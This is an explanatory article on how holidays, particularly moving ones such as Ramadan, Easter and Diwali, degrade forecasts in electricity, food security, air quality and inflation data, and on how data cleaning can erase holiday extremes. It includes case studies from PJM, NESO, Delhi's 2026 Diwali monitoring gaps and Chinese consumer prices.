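The study attributes the small annual gain to the rarity of special days such as Christmas and New Year's Eve. But its figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the holiday group contained 100 days, most of them school holidays. Heat demand is low and easy to forecast in summer, so the average error in this group was smaller than on other days. Any large errors at Christmas or Easter would have been diluted in the holiday group's average as well as in the annual one.

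Leaving such data out is reasonable if only the average size of the errors matters, since local holiday dates can be laborious to collect and the researchers note that a simpler model may be more robust in daily operation. But a heating company also has to decide which plants to run, and the largest forecast errors can matter more for that decision. In December 2016, there was a 1% chance in any hour that the best model's forecast would be too high by more than 115 megawatts, nearly 20% of that month's average demand.

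In the grocery study, Yanchenko and colleagues measured the effect of holidays by leaving Thanksgiving week, Christmas week and the week after Christmas out of the error calculation. The average MAPE over the test year fell by about 7–8%. If that is a proportional reduction, the error in those three weeks was about 2.4 times the error in the other 49. They regard the figure as a lower bound on the possible improvement, because the model still updated on the holiday weeks, which made its later forecasts worse. Both holidays are easier cases than Ramadan, since Christmas has a fixed date and Thanksgiving is always the fourth Thursday in November.

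### French electricity forecasts with and without holidays

Some researchers remove holidays from the data. Ziel (2018), in *Modeling public holidays in load forecasting*, lists removal as an established way to handle them. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) used a standard dataset from EDF, the French electricity company, and excluded every public holiday, the days before and after it, and the whole period from 21 December 2007 to 4 January 2008. It kept the August holidays because the forecasting methods it combined could handle them.

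This is defensible when the aim is to compare methods on ordinary days, since a few very large errors could otherwise decide the result. But the resulting score is a poor guide to how a model will perform over a full year.

A later French benchmark makes it possible to see the difference. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, ran it once on all days and once without holidays and the days next to them, which they removed from both the training and the test data. The training window began in January 2013 and the test ran from September 2022 to February 2023. Doumèche and colleagues added their own method, online WeaKL, to the comparison in 2025. Selected results are:

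| | MAPE, all days | MAPE, no holidays | RMSE, all days | RMSE, no holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous day | 5.5% | 5.0% | 4.0 GW | 4.0 GW |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.9% | 1.58% | 1.4 GW | 1.10 GW |
| Viking | 1.8% | 1.33% | 1.5 GW | 0.98 GW |
| Online WeaKL | 1.5% | 1.17% | 1.14 GW | 0.87 GW |

The last three methods all correct an underlying statistical model as new demand figures arrive. Including holidays raises Viking's MAPE by about a third and its RMSE by about half. The errors from repeating the previous day's demand change much less, probably because that forecast is already badly wrong every Saturday and Monday. The more accurate a model is on ordinary days, the larger the share of its error that comes from holidays.

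Including holidays can also change which method looks best. Viking has a lower RMSE than the dynamic Kalman filter when holidays are excluded. When they are included, Viking's RMSE is slightly higher, but the difference is within the margin of error. A few holidays therefore seem to be enough to erase Viking's advantage on this measure.

A rough calculation gives the size of the holiday errors. France has four national public holidays between September and February. If the benchmark removed only these and the days on either side, it removed 12 of 181 days. Viking's average error on those 12 days would then have been roughly 8%, or six times its error on the other days. This assumes its ordinary-day error was the same in both runs, which may not be quite true because the models were trained on different data.

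The choice also affected the 2023 study's main finding, that mobile phone data improve the forecasts. These data show how many people are at work, so they partly reflect holidays. They reduced the best forecast's RMSE by about 15% across all days but by only 8% when holidays were excluded.

All four public holidays in the test period have fixed dates: 1 November, 11 November, Christmas Day and New Year's Day. France's moving public holidays (Easter Monday, Ascension Day and Whit Monday) fall between late March and mid-June. Even the results for all days therefore include no moving public holiday.

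## Documented forecasting failures in power, travel, health and payments

The French benchmark contained no moving public holiday, but there are published forecast errors for Eid al-Fitr in Indonesia and Easter in Great Britain. The Indonesian study is a research experiment in which the researchers fitted a model to old data, and nobody used its forecasts to run a power system. The British figures are a back-test of an operational forecast, in which the grid operator compares the forecasts it issued with the demand that followed. A large US power grid had a live incident at Christmas 2022, when its operators had to deal with the results of a wrong forecast. Christmas has a fixed date, which should make it easier to forecast than Eid or Easter, but that year it coincided with extreme cold.

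### Eid al-Fitr in East Kalimantan

Sari, Hasanah and Dinata (2023), in *Electricity Load Forecasting in East Kalimantan on Religious Holidays Using SARIMA*, forecast hourly electricity demand in an Indonesian province on Borneo. To forecast the 24 hours of Eid 2018, they joined the hourly readings from Eid in 2015, 2016 and 2017 into one series of 72 readings. They did the same for Christmas. The model therefore had no data from ordinary days.

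SARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own past values and past errors. Apart from a term for past errors, their model is:

Z_t = Z_(t−24) + 2 × (Z_(t−1) − Z_(t−25)) − (Z_(t−2) − Z_(t−26))

Here Z_t is demand in hour t. Because the series contains only holidays, "24 hours earlier" means the same hour of the previous year's holiday. The model starts from demand in that hour and adds a year-on-year change, which it extrapolates linearly from the preceding hours. For the first hour of Eid 2018, the preceding hours are the last hours of Eid 2017, so the model treats the two days as consecutive.

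The mean absolute percentage error was 16.99% for Eid and 8.68% for Christmas. On Eid the forecast was too low during the evening peak, from about 17:00 to 21:00, when a shortage of generating capacity would matter most. Sari and colleagues still judged the model adequate, using a rule of thumb that accepts errors between 10% and 20%.

The study is too small to show that a moving holiday is twice as hard to forecast as a fixed one, because each figure comes from a single day. Eid also fell on a Sunday in 2017 and a Friday in 2018, while Christmas moved only from a Monday to a Tuesday, so the previous year may have been a worse guide for Eid. The paper gives no error for ordinary days, so readers can't tell how much of the 17% error is due to the holiday and how much to the method. The paper also mistakenly cites a p-value of about 0.00001 as evidence that the model's errors follow a normal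 distribution, when such a low value is strong evidence that they do not.

The choice of method can matter a good deal on such days. In another research experiment, *Short-term electricity load forecasting with special days*, Erisen, İyigün and Tanrisever (2025) used hourly data from five Dutch provinces to compare a neural network with a modified form of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from weighted averages of past demand. The modification improved exponential smoothing most on special days, but the neural network was still clearly better on short holidays and had much smaller maximum errors. Exponential smoothing was generally better for forecasts 6 and 12 hours ahead, so comparing only average errors at those lead times could have favoured the method that did worse on short holidays.

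### Easter in Great Britain

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances electricity supply and demand in Great Britain. Every month it publishes the average gap between its day-ahead forecast and actual demand, measured for each half hour. NESO's *Monthly Incentives April 2025 Report* (2025) describes Easter as always difficult to forecast because its date and its alignment with school holidays change each year. The report adds that the first working day after a holiday is often extremely challenging to forecast, particularly now that many people work partly from home.

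The day after Easter Monday, 22 April 2025, had the second-largest average error of the month, at 1,212 megawatts, or 1.8 times the monthly average. Good Friday was among the three worst days of the following April, according to NESO's *April 2026 Monthly Reported Metrics Incentives Report* (2026). The table shows the days NESO singled out in each month.

| Date | Type of day | Average error that day | Average error that month | Causes given by NESO |
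|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | Ordinary Tuesday | 1,498 MW | 671 MW | Solar forecast, other effects on demand |
| 22 April 2025 | First working day after Easter | 1,212 MW | 671 MW | Solar forecast, other effects including behaviour after Easter |
| 1 April 2026 | Wednesday before Easter | 1,313 MW | 753 MW | Solar forecast |
| 3 April 2026 | Good Friday | 1,254 MW | 753 MW | Solar forecast |
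| 9 April 2026 | Thursday after Easter | 1,309 MW | 753 MW | Solar forecast |

Solar power appears in every row because small solar installations reduce demand on the national grid. When the sun is stronger than forecast, national demand is lower than forecast, even if people use as much electricity as expected.

This makes the Easter effect hard to isolate. The largest half-hourly error in April 2026 was 4.8 gigawatts, between 13:30 and 14:00 on Good Friday. National demand that month ranged from 13.9 to 33.2 gigawatts, so the error was between 14% and 35% of demand. NESO blamed the solar forecast rather than the holiday, and solar errors can be large in the early afternoon. An ordinary Tuesday in April 2025 had a larger average error than either of the Easter days in the table.

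The three worst days in April 2026 all fell in the two weeks when most schools were closed. They also fell in the first half of the month, when the weather was unsettled and solar output was probably harder to predict, so either the school closures or the weather could be the reason. The first working day after Easter, 7 April, was not among the three, and the pattern of 2025 did not clearly repeat. Errors at night would be a better test, because solar panels cannot affect them.

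The errors had no serious physical consequences. In both months, the grid's frequency, which drifts when supply and demand do not match, never stayed more than 0.3 hertz from its target for over a minute. The day after Easter 2025 was not unusually expensive to manage either. Balancing the grid cost more than £10 million on only one day that month, 27 April, mainly because the operator had to limit wind power and manage voltage.

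### Christmas 2022 on the PJM grid

PJM runs the power grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Winter Storm Elliott brought severe cold to the region over the Christmas weekend of 2022, and PJM's forecasts of peak demand were about 7% too low on two consecutive days. The figures below come from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023).

| | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Forecast too low by |
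|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | 9,042 MW (6.6%) |
| 24 December | 121,723 MW | 131,113 MW | 9,390 MW (7.2%) |

Elsewhere the report puts the evening peak on 24 December at about 136,000 megawatts, which would make that day's error larger. Sotkiewicz's presentation on PJM's performance in the storm gives an earlier forecast that was further off. At 5:45 on 23 December, PJM forecast demand of 119,745 megawatts for 8:00 the next morning, which was 8.6% too low.

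Three companies supply PJM with hourly weather forecasts for 28 weather stations. A set of models turns these into separate demand forecasts, which PJM combines in a weighted average and updates every hour. Staff then adjust the result by hand, giving holidays extra attention because the models make larger errors when schools and businesses close. At least two days before a holiday, they calculate a correction from the models' errors and the weather on the same holiday in earlier years.

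PJM had trained the models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022. That period includes only three Christmases, none with Christmas Eve on a Saturday, and no cold as severe as that of December 2022. In earlier years, the winter holiday forecasts had more often been too high than too low, so PJM had changed its procedures to correct for this. Such a correction lowers the forecast, which was the wrong direction in 2022.

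On 22 December, forecasters raised their peak forecast for the next day from 124,600 to about 127,000 megawatts. This reduced the error, since the original figure would have been 8.4% too low. They also prepared a preliminary forecast for 24 December, with a peak of 124,000 megawatts.

On 23 December, demand was running below forecast as staff prepared the forecast for the 24th. They concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so the next day. The final peak forecast for the 24th was about 2,300 megawatts below the preliminary one.

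The conclusion was reasonable because holidays usually lower demand, but the cold front was still moving across the region. Winter demand normally peaks in the morning and again in the evening, but that day it rose from about 88,000 megawatts in the hour before 5:00 to 133,000 in the hour before 22:00. Low demand early in the day could have been due to a strong holiday effect or to the cold not having reached many places yet. Only a strong holiday effect would justify a lower forecast for the 24th.

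In the hour ending at 1:00 on the 24th, demand was 124,757 megawatts, more than PJM had forecast for any hour of that day. The lowest demand overnight was higher than the highest demand on any 24 December in the previous ten years, so past Christmases were a poor basis for correcting the forecast. Demand on the 23rd was extreme for the date but not for a winter day, since it almost equalled the peak that PJM had expected for the season.

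PJM avoided cutting off any of its own customers, but came close enough to warn the companies that run its power lines to prepare for it. It ordered power plants to exceed their normal maximum output, paid for reductions in demand and asked the public to save electricity. It also cut exports to neighbouring grids, two of which were cutting off customers at the time. The US Department of Energy issued an emergency order that allowed power plants to exceed their pollution limits, and two plants did so.

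The high overnight demand also left PJM with little stored water in the morning. PJM normally uses spare power at night to pump water uphill into reservoirs and then generates electricity from it during the morning peak, but that night it had no power to spare. A forecast of the daily peak alone would not have revealed this problem.

Power plant failures contributed much more to the emergency than the forecast error did. About 47,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable on the morning of the 24th, five times the error in the peak forecast. PJM had started the 23rd with about 158,000 megawatts of operating capacity, which would have covered the actual peak with 22,000 megawatts to spare if the plants had worked. The failures exceeded the entire expected reserve, of which the forecast error used up nearly a third.

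The $1.8 billion in penalties reported in PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023) was also for plant failures, and was charged to suppliers that failed to deliver the power they had promised, not to anyone responsible for the forecast. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, said the storm contributed to outages for millions of customers in the eastern half of the country, but that total covers many grids and many causes. PJM did recommend improving its forecasts for extreme weather. The American Public Power Association reported that the federal inquiry's early findings also included load forecasting among the areas where grid operators needed to be better prepared.

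PJM named extreme weather and the holiday as the main causes of the forecast error but did not estimate how much each contributed. The case is therefore good evidence that a forecast can fail when a holiday and severe weather coincide, but weaker evidence about the effect of holidays alone.

### Ramadan in food-security forecasts

Ramadan also affects the data that aid agencies use to decide where to send food. Herteux, Räth and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data*, built models for the United Nations World Food Programme. The models used daily telephone surveys in Mali, north-eastern Nigeria, Syria and Yemen to forecast the share of households in each region that do not eat well enough, for each of the next 60 days. This was a research experiment, and the method had not yet been put into operation.

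Islam is the main religion in all four countries. The share of households with insufficient food consumption started to fall during Ramadan and returned to about its earlier level afterwards. Herteux and colleagues describe these dips as among the most noticeable features of the data. They suggest that fasting affects both what people eat and how they report it, and that the exact relationship is probably complex.

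A model that treated the dip as a lasting improvement could direct food away from a region shortly before its reported need rose again. To help prevent such errors, the researchers added an input that is 1 during Ramadan and 0 at other times. They also added the day of the year so the models could learn seasonal patterns separately.

The best model overall used reservoir computing, a kind of neural network in which most of the connections are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the final layer. Each day the network updates its internal state, r, from its previous state and the day's inputs, x:

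r_(t+1) = tanh(A × r_t + W × x_t)

A and W are the fixed random connections, and the function tanh keeps each value between −1 and 1. Because each state depends on the one before, the state on the twentieth day of Ramadan differs from the state on the first, even though the Ramadan input is 1 on both days. The network can therefore learn something about how far into the month a day falls, which a simple model with the same yes-or-no input cannot.

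The end of Ramadan is still a problem because the survey asks what a household ate over the previous seven days. An interview two days after the fast ends mostly covers days in Ramadan, but the Ramadan input is already 0. The answers take several more days to return to normal. The same delay occurs at the start of the month.

The model's typical error was about 5 percentage points across all forecasts, and about 10 when food consumption was getting much worse. Herteux and colleagues did not report a separate error for Ramadan. Their forecasts started at the beginning of each month from June 2022 to May 2023, and only those starting in February, March and April 2023 covered any fasting days, all from a single Ramadan. The study is strong evidence that Ramadan visibly affects the data, but it does not show how well the Ramadan input corrects for that effect.

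### Retail, travel, health and payments

Documenting a holiday failure requires a forecast made in advance, the actual outcome and the errors on comparable ordinary days. Grid operators often publish their forecasts and the outcomes, partly because regulators ask for them. Shops, hospitals and banks seldom have to publish either. The US grocery study by Yanchenko and colleagues comes closest to documenting such a failure, but it was a research experiment and covered only Thanksgiving and Christmas. The New York taxi study did not measure the effect of a moving holiday, and the kidney-stone studies counted patients without testing a hospital's forecast.

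A similar error in a program that predicts blood glucose could harm a person with diabetes. If the program has learned that the person's glucose rises after lunch and relies heavily on the time of day, it will predict the same rise at 13:00 during Ramadan, when the person has eaten nothing since before dawn. Taking insulin in response could push glucose dangerously low. A program that relies mainly on the latest sensor readings would be less affected. This example is hypothetical and doesn't show that any program has failed, but it is a reason to test such programs during Ramadan.

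Fraud detection involves a different kind of error, because the system sorts payments into suspicious and normal ones instead of predicting a quantity. Imagine a bank that handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine payments, or about 5,000. During Ramadan, 10% of genuine payments move to the hours after midnight, when the system wrongly flags 5%:

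- Payments at the new hours produce 99,900 × 5% = 4,995 false alarms.
- The remaining genuine payments produce 899,100 × 0.5% = about 4,495.
- The total is about 9,490, nearly twice as many as before.

The share of alarms that are real fraud would fall from 14% to 8%, even though the amount of fraud had not changed and the system still caught 80% of it. A bank that measured only the share of fraud caught would miss this change, but its customers would notice that the system was blocking more of their genuine payments.

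### Four patterns of error

A forecast has the wrong level when it is too high or too low for the whole holiday. The lunch supplier that forecasts 200 sales on every fasting day makes this error. A single correction for the holiday fixes it if the effect is the same each year. Basing that correction on past errors is risky, as PJM's experience shows. Its earlier holiday forecasts tended to be too high, but in 2022 they were too low.

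**The wrong hourly shape.** The daily total can be right while the individual hours are wrong. Suppose a fast moves some electricity use from the day into the night:

| | Night | Morning | Afternoon | Evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 70 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 400 |
| Actual | 90 | 80 | 90 | 140 | 400 |
| Error | −20 | +20 | +20 | −20 | 0 |

To correct this, the model needs a separate holiday effect for each part of the day. Multiplying the whole forecast by a single holiday factor cannot work, because the forecast needs to go up for two parts of the day and down for two others. On 23 December 2022, PJM's forecast was too high early in the day and much too low by the evening. Staff took the early error as a sign that the whole day's forecast was too high, and expected the error to continue.

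A holiday's effect usually extends beyond its official dates. Britain's large error on 22 April 2025 came after the Easter weekend, on a day that a list of public holidays would mark as ordinary. In the food-security data, the Ramadan effect starts and ends late because the survey asks about the past week. Extra inputs for the days before and after a holiday can help.

A model may forecast electricity demand well on a normal Christmas and on a cold working day but still fail on a very cold Christmas. Adding separate estimates of the holiday and weather effects implies that the holiday lowers demand by the same amount in any weather. This may be wrong, since closing an office saves less electricity if the building still needs heating and its staff are also heating their homes.

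Data on severe cold during holidays are very scarce. If severe cold occurs on one winter day in 50, and a winter holiday lasts three days a year, a severely cold holiday day occurs on average once in about 17 years. PJM's three-year training window would contain 0.18 such days on average. Cold days also tend to cluster, so most three-year windows would contain none. Severe cold can be rarer still during a moving holiday such as Ramadan, which falls outside winter for many years at a time.

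## How data cleaning removes the holiday from the record

Most datasets contain few holidays, and routine data cleaning can delete some of them. Before training a model, analysts usually remove values that look like mistakes, such as a day of zero sales when someone forgot to switch on the till. They set the limits for normal values using ordinary days, so correct values from a holiday can fall outside them.

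Cleaning programs use several kinds of rule:

- A range check deletes any value outside fixed limits. The limits may come from what a sensor can measure or from what someone once considered plausible.
- An outlier filter deletes values that are far from the average or from the recent past.
- Anomaly removal cuts out a whole unusual stretch and often fills the gap with values interpolated from either side.

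Suppose the lunch supplier in Riyadh sells between 150 and 250 lunches on almost every ordinary day. To catch typing errors, it deletes any daily figure below 100 or above 300. This rule works well for eleven months, but it also deletes every day of Ramadan, when the firm sells about 50 lunches a day. A model trained on the remaining days will forecast about 200 lunches for each day of the next fast. Adding a Ramadan variable does not help, because the variable is 0 in every remaining row and the model cannot estimate its effect. If the firm cleans its test data the same way, the test contains no fasting days either, and the model looks accurate.

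A filter that adapts to recent sales fails differently. Suppose it deletes any day that differs by more than 100 lunches from the median of the previous 28 days. For the first 14 days of a 30-day fast, most of those 28 days are ordinary, so the median is 200 and the filter deletes the fasting days. It keeps the rest of the fast. By the end of the fast the median has fallen to 50, so the filter also deletes the first 14 ordinary days that follow. This leaves the model with no data on either changeover, and those are the hardest days to forecast.

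### Diwali 2026 in Delhi

A range check removed much of the worst pollution from India's national air quality record on the night of Diwali, 8 November 2026. Firecrackers release PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. The Central Pollution Control Board, the national regulator, publishes readings from 59 stations in Delhi and uses them to calculate the National Air Quality Index, which stops at 500. When the board introduced the index in 2015, its analysers had a calibrated range of 0 to 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). The range check automatically excludes any hourly reading above that range from the station's 24-hour average, and the hour can then appear as a gap.

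The events unfolded as follows:

- **8 November, evening.** The Supreme Court had permitted certified "green" firecrackers from 8 to 10 pm, according to EconoTimes' *India’s Pollution Board Reviews How It Processes Extreme Delhi Readings* (2026).
- **9 November, 1 to 2 am.** The national record had no PM2.5 reading for 36 of the 59 stations. One station had been blank at the same hour a week earlier.
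- **9 November, before dawn and early morning.** The highest value in the national record was exactly 1,000.0, which two stations reached for 15 minutes each, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi pollution monitors went dark as AQI surged on Diwali* (2026).
- **9 November, later that day.** The Delhi Pollution Control Committee, the city's own agency, released the readings missing for its stations. The peak was 3,744 µg/m³, at Mundka in west Delhi at 2 am, and 11 stations had passed 2,000.
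- **10 November.** The national board explained its range check in a public statement.

The New Indian Express' *Delhi releases missing Diwali-night data* (2026) reported that the city's data contained 125 station-hours (one hour at one station) that were absent from the national record, all above 1,000 µg/m³. Together with the ceiling of exactly 1,000.0, this is strong evidence that the range check removed them.

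The rule does not explain every gap. EconoTimes notes that the board has not linked it to all 36 blank stations. Stations also lose data for other reasons. ThePrint's *Delhi’s AQI monitors didn’t go blank just on Diwali* counted 224 missing hours at one station, Chandni Chowk, in October 2025, which is 30% of the month.

### The board's defence and its critics

The board denied under-reporting the pollution, according to The New Indian Express' *AQI differences with private apps due to methodology, not under-reporting* (2026). It argued that a 24-hour average reflects sustained exposure, while private apps follow brief spikes. It also defended the cap of 500, saying a higher number would not change the health advice.

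These are reasonable arguments for averaging and a cap, but they do not justify leaving hours out. Hindustan Times' *How CPCB’s defence of Delhi's Diwali AQI undercuts its own case* (2026) noted that readings of 450 and 3,744 would have received the same score. The board could therefore have counted the extreme hours without knowing their exact values, and excluding them could only lower the index.

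The calibration argument is stronger, since an analyser may be inaccurate beyond the range it was built for. But Environment Ministry sources quoted in Free Press Journal's *CPCB Admits PM Readings Above 999 µg/m³ Excluded From AQI Calculation* told the news agency ANI that the board had upgraded its instruments over the years while "the methodology has remained the same". One source said of the apparent gaps, "We have the data", but explained that the AQI calculation did not use it. The board said it was discussing how to process readings beyond the range.

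Saurabh Bharadwaj of the opposition Aam Aadmi Party accused the Delhi government of "data fraud" (Mishra, *Delhi AQI data questioned as stations go offline on Diwali night*, 2026). Ajay Maken of the Congress party, also in opposition, alleged that 25 stations had failed to record readings (The New Indian Express, *Delhi's Diwali pollution data incomplete*, 2026).

The evidence so far fits an outdated automatic rule better than selective tampering. The range check was the national board's, and the city's committee released the high readings. This does not explain why nobody changed the rule earlier or what caused the other gaps. The Supreme Court has ordered inspections of stations that were allegedly not working, with reports due on 14 December.

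*Understanding Delhi's Diwali Emission Loads* (Guttikunda, 2024) cites earlier studies that found Diwali peaks above 2,000 µg/m³. After Diwali 2025, the researcher Sunil Dahiya told The Wire (*A Diwali of Epic Proportions*) that most stations had stopped providing data as readings approached 1,000, and that the same thing had happened in earlier years. Some stations recorded higher values, so the technology to measure them existed.

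*Missing AQI data may have hidden Delhi's 'severe' Diwali pollution spike* (Pradhan, 2025) reports that 31 of Delhi's 39 stations lost a total of 173 hours of data that year, 163 of them during peak pollution. The official air quality index for the following day was 351. A Times of India estimate that filled in the missing hours put it above 380. Delhi's environment minister said no data were missing. That could be true of the raw readings, but anyone who trained a model on the published series would still have had the gaps.

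### How far the gaps could have lowered the average

The official figure for the day after Diwali 2026 used readings from 4 pm on 8 November to 4 pm on 9 November. The 59 stations should have produced 1,416 hourly readings in that time. Kumar (2026), in *When Delhi's Pollution Exceeds the Measurement Range*, found that 255 of them, or 18%, were missing. The rest averaged 269 µg/m³. Replacing each missing reading with 1,000 µg/m³ raised the average to 400 µg/m³.

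Kumar calls this a sensitivity estimate, not a corrected average, because nobody has established that all 255 gaps were due to readings above 1,000. A narrower calculation uses only the 125 hours that the city's data confirm, assuming that they all fall within the same 24 hours:

| Treatment of the gaps | Readings used | Average PM2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all 255 | 1,161 | 269 µg/m³ |
| Set the 125 confirmed hours to 1,000, leave out the other 130 | 1,286 | 340 µg/m³ |
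| Set all 255 to 1,000 | 1,416 | 400 µg/m³ |

Even the middle figure is 26% above the average without the gaps. It also understates the confirmed hours, since the true readings were all above 1,000 and one was nearly four times that.

The effect may extend beyond one night. Hindustan Times calculated in *CPCB’s AQI method understates severity of Delhi’s worst pollution days* (2026) that Delhi's air would have been rated "severe" (an index above 400) on two days if the Central Pollution Control Board had followed the index's own definition.

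### What a model would learn from such a record

The following is an inference about models trained on the published data, not a documented failure of one. Let Y be the PM2.5 level in a given hour and X the inputs, including the calendar state. A model trained on complete data to predict the average level estimates:

E[Y | X]

If a range check has deleted every reading above 1,000, the same model estimates:

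E[Y | X, Y ≤ 1,000]

If five hours of a Diwali night have readings of 400, 700, 900, 1,500 and 2,500, the true average is 1,200. The range check removes the last two readings, which lowers the average to 667. The model has the correct date and a Diwali variable, but still learns little more than half the effect.

The range check deletes the most data in the years with the worst pollution. According to The Wire's article, five city-run stations had an hourly reading above 1,000 in 2024, and 14 of 20 did in 2025. The cleaned record therefore makes Diwalis look more alike than they were. A forecaster who relied on it would underestimate how much the holiday's effect varies from year to year and be overconfident about the next Diwali.

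Daily figures can hide the gaps. The board's guide normally requires at least 16 hours of readings for a 24-hour average. A station with 16 hours at 300 µg/m³ and 8 hours at 1,500 has a true average of 700. If the range check removes the eight high hours, the station still meets the requirement and reports 300. Someone who downloads the daily series finds a value for every day and has no reason to suspect that readings are missing.

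The same deletions weaken the test. If a model predicts 900 for an hour when the true level was 3,744, the error does not count because the reading has been deleted. A model that predicted 3,000 would get no credit for being closer. A drift detector that uses only the cleaned data may also raise no alarm.

Kumar proposes recording such readings as "at least 1,000" instead of leaving them blank. Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies beyond a limit, and they have standard methods for using it. In a common one, each ordinary reading y contributes its probability density, f(y | X), to the measure of how well a model fits. Each censored reading contributes the probability of exceeding the limit:

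P(Y ≥ 1,000 | X)

Fitting then favours models that predict very high pollution in those hours. This cannot distinguish 1,100 from 3,744, because estimates above 1,000 depend on the assumed shape of the distribution there. But it is much better than deleting the hours, since deleted hours contribute nothing to the fit.

### Delhi's air quality warning system

Delhi has had an official Air Quality Early Warning System since 2018. Two government institutes run it and issue forecasts three to ten days ahead. Its models calculate pollution from weather forecasts and an emission inventory, which is an estimate of how much each source emits. Gaps in past readings therefore affect it less directly than they would a model trained on those readings, but they still affect any attempt to check or correct its forecasts.

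*How Well can Delhi Predict Air Quality?* (Ignatious and Rafiuddin, 2025) back-tests Delhi's operational forecasting system by comparing its forecasts with the official index over two winters. The Week's *Delhi's pollution forecasting system underpredicts PM2.5 by 30-35 pc* gives the counts for the lower threshold.

| Winter | Days above 300 correctly forecast | Days above 400 correctly forecast |
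|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 83 of 92 | 1 of 15 |
| 2024–25 | 54 of 58 | 5 of 14 |

The system is good at warning that the air will be very poor but usually misses the worst days. Rafiuddin told reporters that it underpredicts PM2.5 by about 30–35% and named old emission inventories as a key reason. The national inventory dates from 2016 and Delhi's from 2021.

None of these figures is specific to Diwali. The evaluation divides each winter into phases, and Diwali falls in the phase from 16 October to 30 November, when farmers burn crop stubble. The score for that phase combines a night or two of firecrackers with more than six weeks of other pollution. The measurements used to score the forecasts also come from the national board, so a Diwali with missing hours could count as less polluted than it was. The system's errors on such days may be larger than the evaluation can measure.

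A new inventory would probably help forecast ordinary winter pollution, but for Diwali it would also have to include firecrackers. Guttikunda describes this problem in a separate, non-government forecasting system for Delhi, whose inventory represents an average day. To model Diwali, the researchers added firecracker emissions based on sales that companies had disclosed in court, about five million kilograms for the city. They estimated that firecrackers can account for up to 30% of emissions on the day, and up to 90% in some areas at peak hours.

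Accurate emissions estimates are not enough to predict pollution levels, which also depend on the weather. Peak and average levels at Diwali 2022 were the lowest since 2015. Guttikunda attributes this to winds and air mixing that dispersed pollution at least twice as well as in previous years, and to the early date, at least a week before the stubble fires began. A forecaster who attributed the low levels to that year's firecracker ban would underestimate pollution under the next ban if the air were still.

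Ignatious and Rafiuddin recommend using machine learning to correct the system's remaining errors. This is sensible in general, but a correction trained on the published readings would have few examples of the extreme hours. It could learn to raise a forecast from 400 to 600 and still have no basis for raising one to 3,000.

### The Spring Festival in China's consumer prices

*Analyzing China's Consumer Price Index Comparatively with that of United States* (Wang, Chen and Tu, 2018) shows that many supposed outliers in Chinese inflation can disappear once a model includes the holiday. Prices in China tend to rise around the Lunar New Year, or Spring Festival, because people buy more while farms and shops supply less. The month of the rise can change with the festival's date. When annual inflation fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in January 2015, many commentators saw a sign of deflation. The paper attributes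 the fall mainly to the festival's date, which moved from 31 January in 2014 to the second half of February in 2015.

Wang and colleagues fitted 81 versions of a standard seasonal model to monthly prices from 2002 to 2016. For each version, they ran a procedure that marks a month as an outlier if adding a one-off shock in that month would significantly improve the fit. They then added variables for how much of the periods before, during and after the festival fell in each month, and ran the procedure again.

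| Model | Outliers across all 81 versions | Average per version |
|---|---|---|
| No holiday variables | 575 | 7.1 |
| With Spring Festival variables | 58 | 0.7 |
| With Spring Festival variables and a term for the 2008 snowstorm | 24 | 0.3 |

The paper gives the first count as 474 elsewhere, but the drop is large with either figure. Before the change, 96% of the outliers were in January or February.

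Automatic cleaning would have removed about six or seven of the 30 Januaries and Februaries in each version. Modelling each as a one-off shock would have been little better, because a shock term for February 2004 makes the model fit that month but has no effect on the forecast for February 2005. A holiday variable lets the model use that month to forecast every later festival.

Including the festival and the snowstorm also reduced the typical error of forecasts one month ahead by 24.5%, measured from 2009 to 2016, but improved forecasts a year ahead by only about 3%. Both figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues used forecasting results from those same years to choose among 147 versions of the holiday variables. The fall in outliers is more convincing, because it is so large and the original outliers were so concentrated around the festival.

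### When removing holiday values is legitimate

Data cleaning should delete incorrect readings. If one sensor reads 3,744 µg/m³ while its neighbours read 80, the sensor is probably faulty. But on Diwali night, 11 stations passed 2,000 µg/m³ within hours of each other, which makes separate faults very unlikely.

Isolating a correct value can also be right if its cause will not return. After Wang and colleagues added the festival variables, many of the remaining outliers were in February 2008, when a long snowstorm hit the region that supplies much of China's winter food. The storm raised prices in the same season as the annual festival, so the researchers gave that month its own term to keep it from distorting their estimate of the usual festival effect.

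A company may leave holidays out of a model meant only for ordinary days if staff or another model forecast the holidays separately. The company should then say that its accuracy figures exclude holidays, as was done in the French electricity benchmarks.

A model that updates itself every week is a harder case. The US grocery model's later forecasts got worse because it updated on the weeks around Thanksgiving and Christmas. Skipping those weeks in the routine update would have been reasonable, but the company would still need to keep their data to estimate a holiday effect once it had enough years.

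In all of these cases, the safest practice is to keep the original value and record the reason for excluding it. An analyst can then compare how often the cleaning program removes data around holidays and at other times. In Delhi, 61% of stations had no reading between 1 and 2 am after Diwali, compared with 2% at the same hour a week earlier. A difference that large is a reason to examine the cleaning rule before training a model on the cleaned data.

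## How statistical agencies adjust for moving holidays

Statistical agencies also remove the effects of holidays from their figures, but they keep every month. They estimate how much a holiday raised or lowered each figure and publish a second series with that amount taken out. This is part of seasonal adjustment, which estimates and removes regular within-year patterns. An economist who sees exports fall in February can then check whether they fell by more than the calendar explains.

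Roberts and White (2015), in *Seasonal Adjustment of Chinese Economic Statistics*, treat each monthly figure, Y, as the product of five parts:

Y = T × S × D × H × I

- T is the trend.
- S is the seasonal part, which repeats in the same months every year.
- D is the effect of the number and type of weekdays in the month.
- H is the effect of moving holidays.
- I is the irregular part, meaning everything left over.

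Dividing Y by S, D and H gives the adjusted figure, which contains only the trend and the irregular part.

### Why averaging the same month across years fails

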